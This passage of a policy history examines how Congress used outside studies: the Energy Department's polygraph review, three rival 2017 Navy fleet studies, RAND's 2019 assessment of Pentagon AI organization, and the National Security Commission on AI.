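But the department had already had the report for six months when it proposed to change nothing. The science was the same in September 2003 as in April, but by then laboratory staff and managers had objected, and so had Domenici, who chaired both the committee that oversaw the department and the subcommittee that funded it. Their objections relied heavily on the study, so its influence is hard to separate from theirs. However, staff had protested against the polygraph before the study committee existed, and the department had wanted a small program in 1999. The study probably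 gave both a respectable way to undo what Congress had done in a panic.

The committee's conclusion covered screening across the federal government, but the order to consider it applied only to the Department of Energy, so other agencies offer a rough comparison. In 2008 the Pentagon increased its counterintelligence screening tests. The committee's call for a broad research program on detecting security threats also got little response. Congress provided $500,000 for a study of new techniques, which led to workshops and a report. Congress had asked which agencies should support the research, but the report did not identify them.

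The order is still law. Congress moved it to section 6224 of Title 10 when it reorganized its nuclear security laws in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, and the U.S. Code still requires the department's rules to take the review into account. The text still includes the six-month deadline, which expired in 2003, and describes the program as "new". The 2006 regulations also remain in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. The National Academies extracts from the 2025 act show that the law still defines the review as the work of Fienberg's committee, so the department must consider the evidence as it stood in 2002.

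## Three rival studies of the future Navy fleet, 2017

Congress put the same question about the Navy to three different kinds of author, whereas the Department of Energy had to consider the findings of a single committee. Section 1067 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2016, enacted on November 25, 2015, required "three independent studies of alternative future fleet platform architectures" for around 2030. A fleet architecture is the mix of ships and aircraft that a navy operates and how it groups them for missions. *Navy Force Structure and Shipbuilding Plans* (O'Rourke, 2017), a Congressional Research Service overview, reprints the section in full.

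The law required one study from the Navy, one from a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), and one from a nonprofit institute with military expertise. An FFRDC run by MITRE, a nonprofit company, did the second, and the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, did the third. All three teams had to be aware of the planned fleet without being limited by it, consider uncrewed systems, and recommend the numbers, kinds and sizes of ships.

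Congress wanted the results by April 1, 2016, about four months after the law passed. Congress gave MITRE until July 1 because its funding started on February 29. The Navy team reported in October, and CSBA published in early 2017.

The Pentagon delegated the work to the Navy's own Assessment Division, which calculates how many ships the Navy needs. That office coordinated all three studies, and its deputy director, Charles Werchado, led the Navy team. In its terms of reference, reprinted in MITRE's *Navy Future Fleet Platform Architecture Study* (2016), the office asked each team to describe operational concepts tied to the fleet it proposed. Its examples were concepts already current in the military, such as "distributed lethality", the spreading of missiles across many ships instead of massing them around an aircraft carrier.

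### The three fleets

| | Existing plan for 2030 | Navy team | MITRE | CSBA | Navy's official goal, December 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ships | 304 | 321 | 322 | 340 | 355 |
| Large aircraft carriers | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Small aircraft carriers | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Attack submarines | 42 | 53 | 61, of which 14 non-nuclear | 66 | 66 |
| Large uncrewed surface vessels | 0 | 88 | No number | 40 | Not counted |
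| Large uncrewed undersea vessels | 10 | 48 | No number | 40 | Not counted |

MITRE proposed changes to the existing shipbuilding plan, so its carrier and submarine figures here come from applying those changes. Its total of 322 seems to include every ship ordered by 2030, although a submarine ordered that year would take years to build.

CSBA's plan for ten small carriers is less radical than it looks because it would start with the Navy's existing large amphibious ships, which the other teams counted separately, and later replace them with purpose-built carriers. *Restoring American Seapower* (Clark, Haynes and colleagues, 2017) also proposed 42 patrol vessels, which don't count toward the fleet total under the Navy's rules. Including them would raise the total to 382.

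The uncrewed vessels also differ. The U.S. Navy's *Alternative Future Fleet Platform Architecture Study* (2016) describes a surface boat about 80 feet long, with a range of 200 to 300 nautical miles, that larger ships could carry to the combat area. Werchado described it as a patrol boat turned into a "robot boat" with four cruise missiles. CSBA modeled its surface vessels on Sea Hunter, a much larger experimental vessel built for the Pentagon's research agency, and wanted them mainly for jamming, deception and listening for submarines.

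### Why the numbers differ

All three teams expected China and Russia to be the main opponents. They all worried about long-range missiles that could hit a carrier before its aircraft were close enough to attack, but they disagreed about how to respond.

MITRE thought the Navy could not rely on hiding its ships for long, because commercial satellites would soon pass over parts of the ocean more than 40 times a day. Ships would have to survive being found, but shooting down missiles with missiles was very expensive. One type of interceptor cost about $14 million, so filling a destroyer's 96 launch tubes with it would cost more than $1.3 billion, compared with $1.7 billion for the destroyer itself. MITRE proposed using a guided shell that cost $20,000 to $70,000 and could be fired from ordinary deck guns. It therefore wanted a new frigate with two guns.

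Werchado's team wanted to make the fleet hard to target. He told a House subcommittee in March 2017 that whichever side finds its target and fires first "almost always wins", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *An Independent Fleet Assessment of the U.S. Navy* (2018). His team proposed spreading out the fleet so that an enemy would face up to ten times as many groups of ships. It turned to uncrewed vessels partly because they are quick to build. When Werchado told Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, that 75 percent of the current fleet would still be in service in 2030, Richardson replied that this was true only if he kept buying the same things.

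CSBA was most concerned with preventing a war. Its team thought that China or Russia could seize a nearby objective before American reinforcements arrived, so enough ships had to be in the region already. This requires a bigger fleet, because keeping one ship always on station takes four ships if each deploys for six months in every two years. It also favors crewed vessels. Bryan Clark, who led the study, told the subcommittee that an uncrewed patrol boat could not simply start shooting at people who wandered up to it in peacetime.

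The budget probably affected the totals as much as the threat did. MITRE reran the Navy's own method for sizing the fleet with a harder scenario, in which the United States defeats one major power while deterring another. The result was 414 ships, 110 more than planned. MITRE called building that many unrealistic and instead proposed 322 ships with better weapons.

MITRE presented its plan as roughly affordable, at $17.1 billion a year for shipbuilding against an expected budget of $16.9 billion. The plan's figure leaves out support ships, which the budget figure includes. MITRE also assumed that money for new ballistic missile submarines would come from elsewhere, and its new weapons would add about $3 billion a year. Clark and colleagues' plan would cost more, at $23.2 billion a year for shipbuilding, 18 percent above the Navy's plan. The Navy team expected tight budgets and higher operating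 costs but did not publish a total cost.

The third big assumption was about software. Clark said CSBA had been conservative about whether computers could match weapons to targets without human help. If they could, he said, the number of crewed ships might fall from about 350 to the "lower 300s", roughly the number the other two teams reached. MITRE assumed that the Pentagon would not let uncrewed systems fire on their own, and doubted that their communications would survive jamming and hacking. It recommended more experiments before the Navy decided how to use these systems.

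### Did the author matter?

The Navy team, which might have been expected to defend the existing fleet, proposed the biggest shift to uncrewed vessels and would have cut the planned number of carrier-based strike fighters from 812 to 470. MITRE, an FFRDC that might have been expected to be gentle with its sponsor, was the harshest about Navy programs. It wanted to end production of the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS), a small and troubled warship, delay a new carrier, and defer or reduce purchases of the F-35C fighter. CSBA's fleet was the closest to the Navy's official goal, although an outside think tank might have been expected to be the boldest.

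Werchado's explanation was that his team had skipped the usual internal review. In an official Navy study, he said, the surface, submarine and aviation branches and the Marines would each have complained that their part was too small. If he was right, freedom from review mattered more than who employed the analysts. The team still worked with familiar ideas, though, and one member, Steve Anderson, dissented because it had considered only one way of fighting.

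Bias in the usual sense is most likely in the advice on the LCS. CSBA wanted to keep building the ship until a larger frigate was ready, and one of its six authors, Craig Hooper, had been a vice president at Austal USA, which builds it. There is no evidence that this influenced the advice, and the Navy team, which had no such link, also kept 28 of the ships.

The three teams were also less independent of each other than the law intended. Rear Admiral Jesse Wilson, who ran the Assessment Division, told the subcommittee that there was "not a lot of difference in the DNA of the groups here." Clark had worked in that division and later for the head of the Navy, and MITRE had borrowed the division's method. All three teams wanted more attack submarines than the existing plan provided. Their agreement could mean that the case for submarines was strong, or that people trained in the same office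 tend to reach the same answer.

There was only one team of each type, so nobody can separate the effect of the institution from the effect of the people in it, or from MITRE's four-month deadline. Another think tank might have recommended a smaller Navy. The studies also did not establish which fleet would fight best, because the Navy team had no time to assess its fleet's performance in detail and each team used its own assumptions. In March 2017 the Navy put members of all three teams into a war game to compare the designs, and Wilson promised to report the results to Congress.

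### How 355 ships became the goal

The Navy announced its 355-ship goal on December 15, 2016, replacing a goal of 308. CSBA's *Analysts Developing New Fleet Designs Ahead of Updated Ship Requirement* reported that Clark expected the three studies to inform the new number. But the Navy had begun its calculation in January 2016, before any of the studies was finished, by asking regional commanders what forces they wanted and then trimming their requests. According to O'Rourke, the Navy said it had assumed it would replace its ships with similar ones in similar numbers. It had not considered alternatives that the studies might suggest.

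A fleet of about 350 ships had plenty of other support. A 1993 Pentagon review and a 2010 independent panel had each recommended 346 ships, and a 2014 panel gave 346 as the top of its range. Donald Trump had campaigned on 350. O'Rourke also cited China's naval buildup, Russian activity at sea and the strain of long deployments on crews.

Politicians and Navy officials used the studies to support a bigger fleet, sometimes loosely. A few minutes after MITRE's Sunoy Banerjee told the House subcommittee that he recommended 322 ships, its senior Democrat, Joe Courtney, proposed to "stipulate you all have the same number at the end of the day." Two months later, the U.S. Navy's *The Future Navy* (2017) gave "on the order of 350 ships" as a consistent conclusion of the past year's studies. That number fits CSBA's fleet but not MITRE's or the Navy team's, which has 321 ships without the uncrewed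 vessels and 457 with them. Senator John McCain, chair of the Armed Services Committee, called CSBA's study the right starting point for the new administration's review and said it had much in common with his own white paper, according to a news story reposted by Pacific Sentinel (2017).

In December 2017, section 1025 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2018 made it national policy to have at least 355 ships "as soon as practicable". The section set no date and provided no money. In 2025 the Navy still had fewer than 300.

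### What the Navy already had in mind

The Navy team's central idea was distributed lethality. Werchado said that the Navy's surface forces had proposed it two years earlier and that his team had extended it to the whole fleet. He didn't think the study contained any "new, brilliant ideas". The team took its small carrier from a 2016 RAND study.

The studies are more likely to have influenced the Navy's choice of frigate. Both MITRE and CSBA wanted a larger, better-armed ship than the LCS, and MITRE advised the Navy to save time by licensing a foreign design, giving German and Italian examples. In July 2017 the Navy asked industry for ideas for a new frigate, although Clark told the Senate that its minimum requirements set a "low bar". In 2020 it chose a design based on the Italian frigate. This closely matched MITRE's advice on getting a ship quickly, but it matched MITRE's purpose for the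 ship less well because the Navy's version left out the large guns that were MITRE's reason for wanting it. The Navy then changed the design so much that it lost most of the time it had hoped to save. In November 2025 it canceled all but the first two ships.

The Navy also kept buying the LCS after MITRE advised it to stop. In 2021 it halted work on the electromagnetic railgun, which MITRE had hoped would fire guided shells much farther.

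### Uncrewed vessels and the testing rule

The Navy had also been interested in uncrewed vessels before the studies. Its existing plan included ten large undersea ones, and both of CSBA's main examples, Sea Hunter and Boeing's Echo Voyager submarine, already existed. The Navy team and CSBA proposed many more large vessels, 136 and 80 respectively. O'Rourke (2017) told the Senate that by July 2017 Navy officials seemed to be hedging on the 355-ship goal, partly because of growing interest in very large uncrewed vehicles that might be launched from a pier. The Navy team had described its own large vessels as "pier-launched", which hints that its study influenced them.

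In 2019 the Navy asked to buy ten large uncrewed surface vessels over five years. Each would carry missiles to supplement those on crewed warships. MITRE had recommended a cheap, crewed "magazine ship" for the same job, and the Navy had planned a similar "arsenal ship" in the 1990s.

Congress thought the Navy was moving too fast. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, it barred the Navy from moving its medium and large surface vessels into full development until it had proved their main machinery, in part by running it for 30 days without stopping. This was consistent with MITRE's advice to experiment first, but the LCS was a more obvious reason for caution, because the Navy had bought many of those ships before their equipment worked. The first purchase of a large vessel slipped to 2025 and then to 2027.

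The undersea program was also delayed. In 2019 the Navy ordered five Orca submarines, based on Echo Voyager. In 2022 GAO found that they were at least three years late and 64 percent over their original cost estimate.

In 2023 the Navy raised its goal to 381 crewed ships and added 134 large uncrewed vessels, close to the 136 that Werchado's team had proposed. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the Navy had revised its plans several times since that proposal and the vessels were different. In 2025 the Navy combined its medium and large uncrewed surface programs into one for simpler craft that carry weapons and sensors in shipping containers. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act provided about $2.1 billion that year for medium uncrewed surface vessels.

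## RAND's 2019 study of artificial intelligence in the Pentagon

Congress decided what kinds of author should study the Navy's future fleet, but when it ordered a study of artificial intelligence (AI) in the Pentagon less than three years later, it left the choice of author open. The director of the Pentagon's new AI office hired RAND, which had to assess his office along with the rest of the department. RAND judged the department badly prepared and recommended giving the office more power. Congress strengthened the office a year later, mostly in ways that RAND had not proposed, and the Pentagon has since reversed the most important change.

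### Who asked for what

Section 238 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, enacted on August 13, 2018, required the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's AI work and put one senior official in charge of it. Subsection (e) gave that official a year to study advances in AI and the department's needs, consult experts inside and outside government, and report to the defense committees. On a plain reading, Congress asked the department to study itself with outside help.

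In December 2018 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), asked RAND's National Defense Research Institute, an FFRDC, for an independent assessment. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes the study as "in the spirit of" subsection (e). The wording is careful because Shanahan was not yet the official Congress had in mind. The deputy secretary of defense gave him that role in October 2019, after RAND had finished its government interviews.

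The JAIC was only six months old. A deputy secretary had created it by memo in June 2018 to speed up the military's use of AI. The memo came nearly seven weeks before the law containing Section 238, although the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the JAIC as a product of that section.

On January 11, 2019, the study's leader met the congressional staff who had drafted the section and asked what they wanted. The staff and Shanahan's office both said they wanted a look inward, at whether the department was in a position to build and buy AI well, although the section's call for a national-level review of the department's "competitiveness" in AI sounds like a comparison with China. The staff already had plenty of reports on the technology and its military uses, and thought some "myth busting" would be more useful. They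 also wanted a method that would work for other technologies later.

In an Academies study, a change like this would normally have to go into the statement of task. For this study a conversation was enough, though RAND described the meeting in its report.

Shanahan's office also left ethics out of the study, because the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary, was already drafting ethical principles for military AI, which it approved in October 2019. Leaving ethics out was a sensible way to avoid duplication, but Congress had not excluded the subject.

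### 102 interviews and no scale

The 24 authors asked how well the department could build or buy, test, field and maintain AI "at scale", meaning beyond demonstrations and isolated uses. They divided the question into six parts:

- **Organization:** strategy, money and who has authority over what.
- **Advancement:** research, prototypes and testing.
- **Adoption:** buying AI, fielding it and changing procedures to suit it.
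- **Innovation:** the department's own culture and its ways of bringing in outside ideas.
- **Data:** what the department collects, who may use it and where it is stored.
- **Talent:** how the department finds, keeps and promotes people with AI skills.

Most of the evidence came from 102 interviews of about an hour each: 59 in the Department of Defense, nine in other federal bodies, 25 in industry and nine in universities. The interviewers took notes instead of recording, so that people would speak freely, and later sorted the notes by theme. The team also wrote six historical case studies, including one on how the military adopted drones. It reviewed the department's AI spending too, but that review is in an annex closed to the public.

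RAND acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. The sample depended partly on who agreed to talk, especially among companies. The team did not interview the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories or other FFRDCs. Transportation Command is the only combatant command (a headquarters that runs military operations) on its list of interviewees' employers. So RAND probably heard much more from people who develop, buy and staff AI projects than from people who would use the results in combat.

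RAND's six-part framework has no scale, a weakness RAND didn't mention. RAND criticized the department for setting goals without baselines or metrics, but it published no baseline for its own judgment that the department was "significantly challenged" in all six respects. That judgment can't show how far behind the department was, or whether another organization of that size would have done better.

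### What was wrong

RAND most harshly criticized how the department had treated the JAIC. Other parts of the department were supposed to coordinate with the JAIC on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year, but the JAIC couldn't redirect money or stop a project that didn't fit the strategy. At most, it could list the projects, and even that was difficult because nobody agreed on what counted as an AI project and the budget did not show AI spending inside larger systems. Many interviewees did not know what the JAIC was for, and RAND suspected that the department hadn't decided.

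The services were no better organized. The Army's AI strategy concentrated on combat and the Air Force's on data and infrastructure, and neither strategy included measures of progress. A captain co-led the Air Force's AI team, which RAND took as a sign that the Air Force wasn't making a serious effort to centralize.

RAND wrote that current testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI worked properly and safely, particularly where a failure could endanger people. The problem also existed outside the military, and none of the interviewees could say which line of research would solve it.

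The Pentagon also had problems with its data. An Army database might list the number of tanks at a base with no indication of whether the count covered working tanks, tanks assigned to a unit or every tank present. Some offices refused to share data because they feared a security breach, and others because having it gave them influence. Poor or missing data had been a main obstacle for Project Maven, which uses machine learning to help people analyze drone video, and for an early JAIC project on predicting when equipment needs maintenance.

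RAND also tried to lower expectations about timing. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), a short summary of the study, gives figures for the study's rule of thumb. Investments made in 2019 would lead to widespread use within five years in administrative work, in five to ten years in mission support, such as Project Maven, and in more than ten years in weapons.

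The middle estimate has proved fairly accurate. The Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that grew out of Project Maven, was spreading fast through the armed forces in 2026 (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). The estimate for weapons may prove too long. A former official said that opponents were already using advanced autonomy on the battlefield (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’*, 2025).

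### Two ways to strengthen the JAIC

RAND made 11 recommendations. The most important was to match the JAIC's authority and resources to its mission, and RAND offered two ways to do it.

Option 1 was to give the JAIC power over the services' AI budgets and staffing. RAND said this would probably require Congress to act, and acknowledged that it conflicted with a recent congressional reform. That reform, which took effect in February 2018, had split up the Pentagon's main acquisition office and returned much of its power to the services.

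Option 2 would need no new law. The JAIC director would chair a council with one AI leader from each service, and each service would create or strengthen its own central AI office. The director could advise the services but not overrule them. Under either option, the director would present at the deputy secretary's main management meeting at least once a year. Under Option 2, the deputy secretary could then order the services to act.

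RAND didn't choose between the options. Its evidence for centralizing at all was rather thin, mostly industry interviews and writing on how organizations change. One interviewee said that starting with a central team had been key to their organization's success and that decentralizing too early would probably have hurt it. But the Pentagon, as RAND conceded, is more like a conglomerate than a single company because the services are historically independent, so the lesson is harder to apply there.

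The table compares the main recommendations with what had happened by November 2026.

| RAND's recommendation | What happened | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| JAIC power over service budgets and staffing | Not adopted; the JAIC got limited power to sign its own contracts | Congress had just returned power to the services |
| Or a council of service AI leaders | Congress created a board of outside experts | Congress's own design |
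| Yearly access to the deputy secretary's meeting | The JAIC director reported to the deputy secretary from 2021 | The AI commission |
| A five-year plan with measures of progress | The Pentagon was ordering a new AI strategy in August 2025 | White House policy |
| Better science and practice of testing | Congress ordered a testing framework in December 2025 | Many advisers, RAND among them |
| Better collection and sharing of data | New access rules from 2021; one chief for data and AI from 2022 | Congress and the Pentagon, perhaps with some help from RAND |
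| More openness, to attract talent | The office's website named only two leaders | The Pentagon's own choice |

### The 2021 defense law

On the day RAND released the report in December 2019, Breaking Defense predicted that Congress would certainly at least consider strengthening the JAIC. Section 232 of the fiscal year 2021 NDAA, which became law on January 1, 2021, took the JAIC away from the department's chief information officer and put its director directly under the deputy secretary (AGORA, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C*, 2021).

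The change matches the advice of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in the same 2018 law, much better than it matches RAND's. RAND's interviewees had suggested that the JAIC should report directly to the Secretary or the deputy, but RAND only mentioned the idea and left it out of both options. In March 2020 NSCAI formally recommended this reporting line and proposed enacting it in the 2021 NDAA.

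FedScoop's *Lawmakers want Joint AI Center directly under deputy secretary of Defense* reported that a House subcommittee put the change in its draft that June. In September, four of the commissioners endorsed the House provision, telling a House subcommittee that it would help the department adopt AI "at scale" (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2020, *Joint Written Testimony*).

NSCAI cited RAND only in two footnotes to these proposals. One listed the study among earlier reviews that the commissioners considered "constrained to making changes within the existing structures", an unfair description of Option 1. The other cited a page where RAND mentions Shanahan's new role.

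The subcommittee's wording resembles RAND's in one place. The subcommittee wanted to "ensure data access and visibility" for the JAIC, and RAND had complained that the JAIC lacked visibility. But RAND mostly meant that people didn't know what the JAIC did, while the subcommittee probably meant that the JAIC should be able to see the services' data. RAND more likely contributed by persuading the committees that the JAIC was too weak for its job. They received that assessment just before they started work on the bill, from a study that their own staff had helped to frame.

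Congress also let the JAIC sign its own contracts for the first time (AGORA, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808*). The director could commit up to $75 million a year to new contracts until October 1, 2025, with at least ten staff moved from elsewhere in the department. For comparison, in 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had announced a multiyear AI campaign worth $2 billion. Option 1 was meant to give the JAIC a say over what the Army and Navy bought, which section 808 did not do. The commission's March proposals on the Pentagon's organization didn't ask for contracting power either.

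Option 2 was no more successful. The House draft had included a board of senior officers, Pentagon civilians and business leaders, which somewhat resembled RAND's council. The final law limited membership to experts from outside the department, so the services could not use the board to settle their differences with the JAIC.

Congress came closer to RAND's position on data. It ordered the department to issue rules within 180 days that would let the JAIC find, use and share the services' data and AI models. Congress had already promised access to information in the 2018 law, before RAND reported, but RAND's account of offices hoarding data was a good reason to be more specific.

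Section 235 required the department to assess whether it could ensure that the AI it bought was ethically developed. The commission had recommended such an assessment, but RAND could hardly have done so because its sponsor had told it not to address ethics.

The 2021 law also repealed subsection (e), which had ordered the study, probably because the department had already delivered its report. Congress had asked for a repeat of the fuel economy study, but it didn't ask for one here, even though its staff had asked RAND for a method that others could reuse.

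### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The JAIC lasted about another year. In a memo of December 8, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the department to create a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to succeed it. Two more memos in February 2022 set out the new office's role. Its chief oversaw the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, and worked closely with the department's chief data officer.

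The merger plan came from the Pentagon. RAND had treated the JAIC and the chief data officer as separate bodies, each with its own tasks, and had not proposed combining them. Still, RAND's finding that bad data was holding back AI is a fair argument for a merger, so the study may have made the idea easier to accept.

Hicks kept the direct reporting line to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service credits her reorganization with creating it, although Congress had ordered the same change for the JAIC nearly a year earlier. Congress had guaranteed the line for only two years, after which it would continue only if the deputy secretary decided to keep it and told the defense committees.

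On August 14, 2025, a later deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg said this would unify AI strategy, development and use, and cited the White House's AI Action Plan. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion".

Shanahan, by then retired, told Breaking Defense that the move would make more sense if the military had got much further in adopting AI. RAND had reasoned similarly in 2019, expecting a central AI office to become unnecessary once AI had spread through the department, which it thought would take at least ten years. Another former official was less concerned about bringing AI into the department's normal processes, since every service now had its own AI organization, but worried that a research office would be slow to get AI into use.

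The Pentagon can argue that the move didn't decentralize anything. According to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* (the department adopted that secondary name in September 2025), Michael now leads a single group that includes the CDAO, DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office. This is more centralized than anything RAND proposed for research and prototyping, though the AI office still has no power over the services' budgets.

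Congress has moved two other offices out from under the Pentagon's research chief. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, it ordered the director of the Defense Innovation Unit to report directly to the Secretary, after senior officials had reportedly said that reporting to the research chief "impeded" the unit's influence. Congress had earlier moved the Strategic Capabilities Office back under the deputy secretary, and the commission cited that move as a precedent for raising the JAIC's status.

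After President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Its programs continued. But Vincent found that its redesigned website listed only the head of the office and the principal deputy, and the Pentagon would not say who was running the Maven Smart System. RAND had found in 2019 that people in the department and in industry were unsure what the AI office did, and by late 2026 the public had little information about who worked there.

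### Testing, seven years later

Later policy has matched RAND's advice on testing more closely than its advice on organization. In December 2025 Congress ordered the department to set up a team to write standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The same law calls for common requirements for "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where people can try out AI safely. RAND's interviewees had said in 2019 that they wanted sandbox policies. Congress also created a working group to make data from different parts of the department compatible.

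It is hard to credit RAND with these provisions, because everyone it interviewed about testing already thought testing was a serious problem, and six years of using AI had given the department its own reasons to worry. But the provisions suggest that the 2019 diagnosis was sound and that the department had not fixed the problems by itself.

### Did RAND go easy on its client?

When the report came out, Breaking Defense warned readers that Shanahan had hired RAND and said RAND was respected for its scholarship but "not known for challenging the fundamental premises" of the department's questions.

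RAND wrote that the department had failed the JAIC, that the services' AI offices had unclear powers and that nobody could properly test the products. It also thought the mission of the JAIC, its client, was too vague to plan around. It advised the JAIC to start with administrative work, though it admitted this was less exciting than combat. The JAIC was planning to move into combat missions in 2020, according to Federal News Network's *DoD may be holding itself up on implementing AI, report says*.

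RAND criticized the department severely but accepted its sponsor's premises. It started from the assumptions that AI would transform the military and that the department should therefore spread it widely, instead of adopting a few useful tools. It took these from Section 238 and the Defense Innovation Board. It also assumed that the JAIC was the center of the department's AI effort and would remain so for several years, which led easily to the finding that the JAIC needed more power. Most of the criticism was of people who were not giving Shanahan's office enough authority or support, so he had little reason to mind it.

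Dana Deasy, the Defense Department's chief information officer and Shanahan's boss, called the report "thorough and thoughtful" and said the department would consider it alongside the work of the commission and the Defense Innovation Board.

In RAND's defense, it stated its assumptions openly, and both Congress and the Pentagon had instructed it to look inward. But RAND did not recommend moving the JAIC up a level, though it had heard the idea from its own interviewees, and this omission does fit the warning. Three months later, a commission whose members Congress had mostly chosen recommended the move. It meant taking the JAIC away from Deasy, whose organization included the office that was paying for RAND's study. There is no evidence that anyone asked RAND to leave the idea out. RAND may have thought that budget power mattered more, and the demotion of 2025 shows how easily a deputy secretary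 can undo a reporting line.

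## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 to 2021

The NDAA for fiscal year 2019, which led to the RAND study, also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in section 1051. Congress took the commission's advice much more readily than RAND's. RAND examined one department for one of its offices, while the commission advised Congress and the President on the whole government and attached draft bills to its advice. By the commission's own count, the defense law of January 2021 contained more than 19 of its recommendations, two months before it approved its final report. The commission was also sued for meeting in secret and publicly criticized for having so many members from companies that sell AI to the government.

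### Fifteen members, fourteen appointers

Congress told the commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security and defense. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists the subjects Congress included in this order. Most concern competitiveness, investment, data and the workforce, but the list also includes the risks of military use and ethics, which RAND's sponsor had told RAND to leave out.

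Members of Congress chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners. The chairs and senior minority members of six committees each picked one, and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked the other three. Senator Mark Warner first chose another senator, Martin Heinrich, according to Inside Defense. He then replaced Heinrich with Chris Darby, who ran In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the intelligence agencies.

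Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. The vice chair, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defense and is credited with starting Project Maven. The other members included technology executives, laboratory directors, a university president and a former member of the Federal Communications Commission.

Congress required the Pentagon to pay for the commission. A memo that the Department of Defense (2020) released in response to a records request implements the transfer of $10 million from its budget, as section 1051 provided. Shanahan had hired RAND and could have declined to hire it again, but the department had no such power over the commission.

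The commission couldn't compel anyone to give it information. Congress has given only 12 commissions subpoena power since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (Straus and Wolanin, 2022). The 2018 law that created the AI commission also created one of the 12, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. The AI commission depended on cooperation and seems to have had plenty, with more than 100 briefings in its first year.

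Congress wanted a report within six months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), which meant February 2019. The commissioners first met as a group on March 11, after the deadline had passed, and delivered an initial report in July 2019. Congress later extended the commission's life by a year, to October 2021.

### Draft bills on the NDAA's calendar

The encryption committee had written one report and waited for the government to react. Schmidt's commission thought this would not work for AI, because the technology changed too fast. The commissioners wrote that assessing it at a single point in time would be like trying to "catch lightning in a bottle". They issued interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, with quarterly recommendations in between, and often included draft legislation for their proposals.

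This suited Congress's timetable, because the armed services committees write most of the NDAA in the spring and summer. The commission's March 2020 memo, with an appendix of legislative language, arrived just before they started. In July the commission made 35 more recommendations, including one for an accredited university to train AI specialists for the government (VentureBeat (2020)). By September, when four commissioners testified to a House subcommittee, both the House and Senate versions of the bill contained some of the commission's proposals.

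Comparing the commission's draft legislative text with the law shows which proposals Congress adopted, but it is less helpful for judging influence. In their NSCAI testimony, the commissioners described "close collaboration" with Congress, so some of the proposals may have started with congressional staff. In that case, the commission's contribution was the endorsement of fifteen prominent people, which still has some value in a bill that runs to thousands of pages.

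### "This will be expensive"

The commissioners approved the 756-page final report at a meeting on March 1, 2021. Its main goal was for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. At the meeting, Work said that a few more Pentagon jobs for Silicon Valley technologists "just won't cut it" and that the plan would be expensive (Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021)).

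Most of the money the commission sought was for research. It wanted non-defense spending on AI research to double every year to $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. It also wanted to triple the number of national AI research institutes.

To get more talent into government, the commission proposed a degree-granting digital service academy, whose graduates would join the civil service, and a corps of technologists who would work for the government part-time or for short periods. It also proposed doubling the number of employment-based green cards and giving one to every AI PhD graduate of an accredited American university. It considered immigration a "national security imperative", partly because attracting researchers to the United States could slow China down.

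The commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the vice president, to write a national technology strategy. It set a target of staying two generations ahead of China in chips and suggested a large tax credit for chip manufacturers. It also wanted intelligence agencies to fully automate many of their tasks by 2030 (VentureBeat).

### How many became law

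The figure usually cited for the commission's success comes from the commission itself. *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* (Leishman, 2021) reports its September 2021 announcement that "over 19" of its recommendations were in the 2021 defense law. Other accounts come from sympathetic groups. NDIA (2021), the defense industry's trade association, listed several acts and bills without giving numbers, and With Honor, an advocacy group, counted the proposals that it had itself lobbied for.

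| Law or bill | What became of it | Recommendations counted | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDAA for fiscal year 2021 | Law in January 2021 | More than 19 | The commission |
| NDAA for fiscal year 2022 | Law in December 2021 | 7 "priorities" | With Honor |
| Intelligence Authorization Act | Law | No figure | NDIA |
| US Innovation and Competition Act | Passed the Senate but never became law under that name | No figure | NDIA |

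Adding 19 and 7 would not give a valid score, because a "priority" may cover several recommendations or part of one, and With Honor's list may not include everything that passed. There is also no agreed total of recommendations from which to calculate an adoption rate, and the July 2020 batch alone had 35 items. Nobody independent seems to have compared the laws with the recommendations line by line.

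Even so, 19 is a lot, since most studies in this history got one or two of their ideas into a statute, often years later. Oddly, all 19 came from interim advice. The final report got the most press coverage but has a thinner documented record of influence than the earlier memos.

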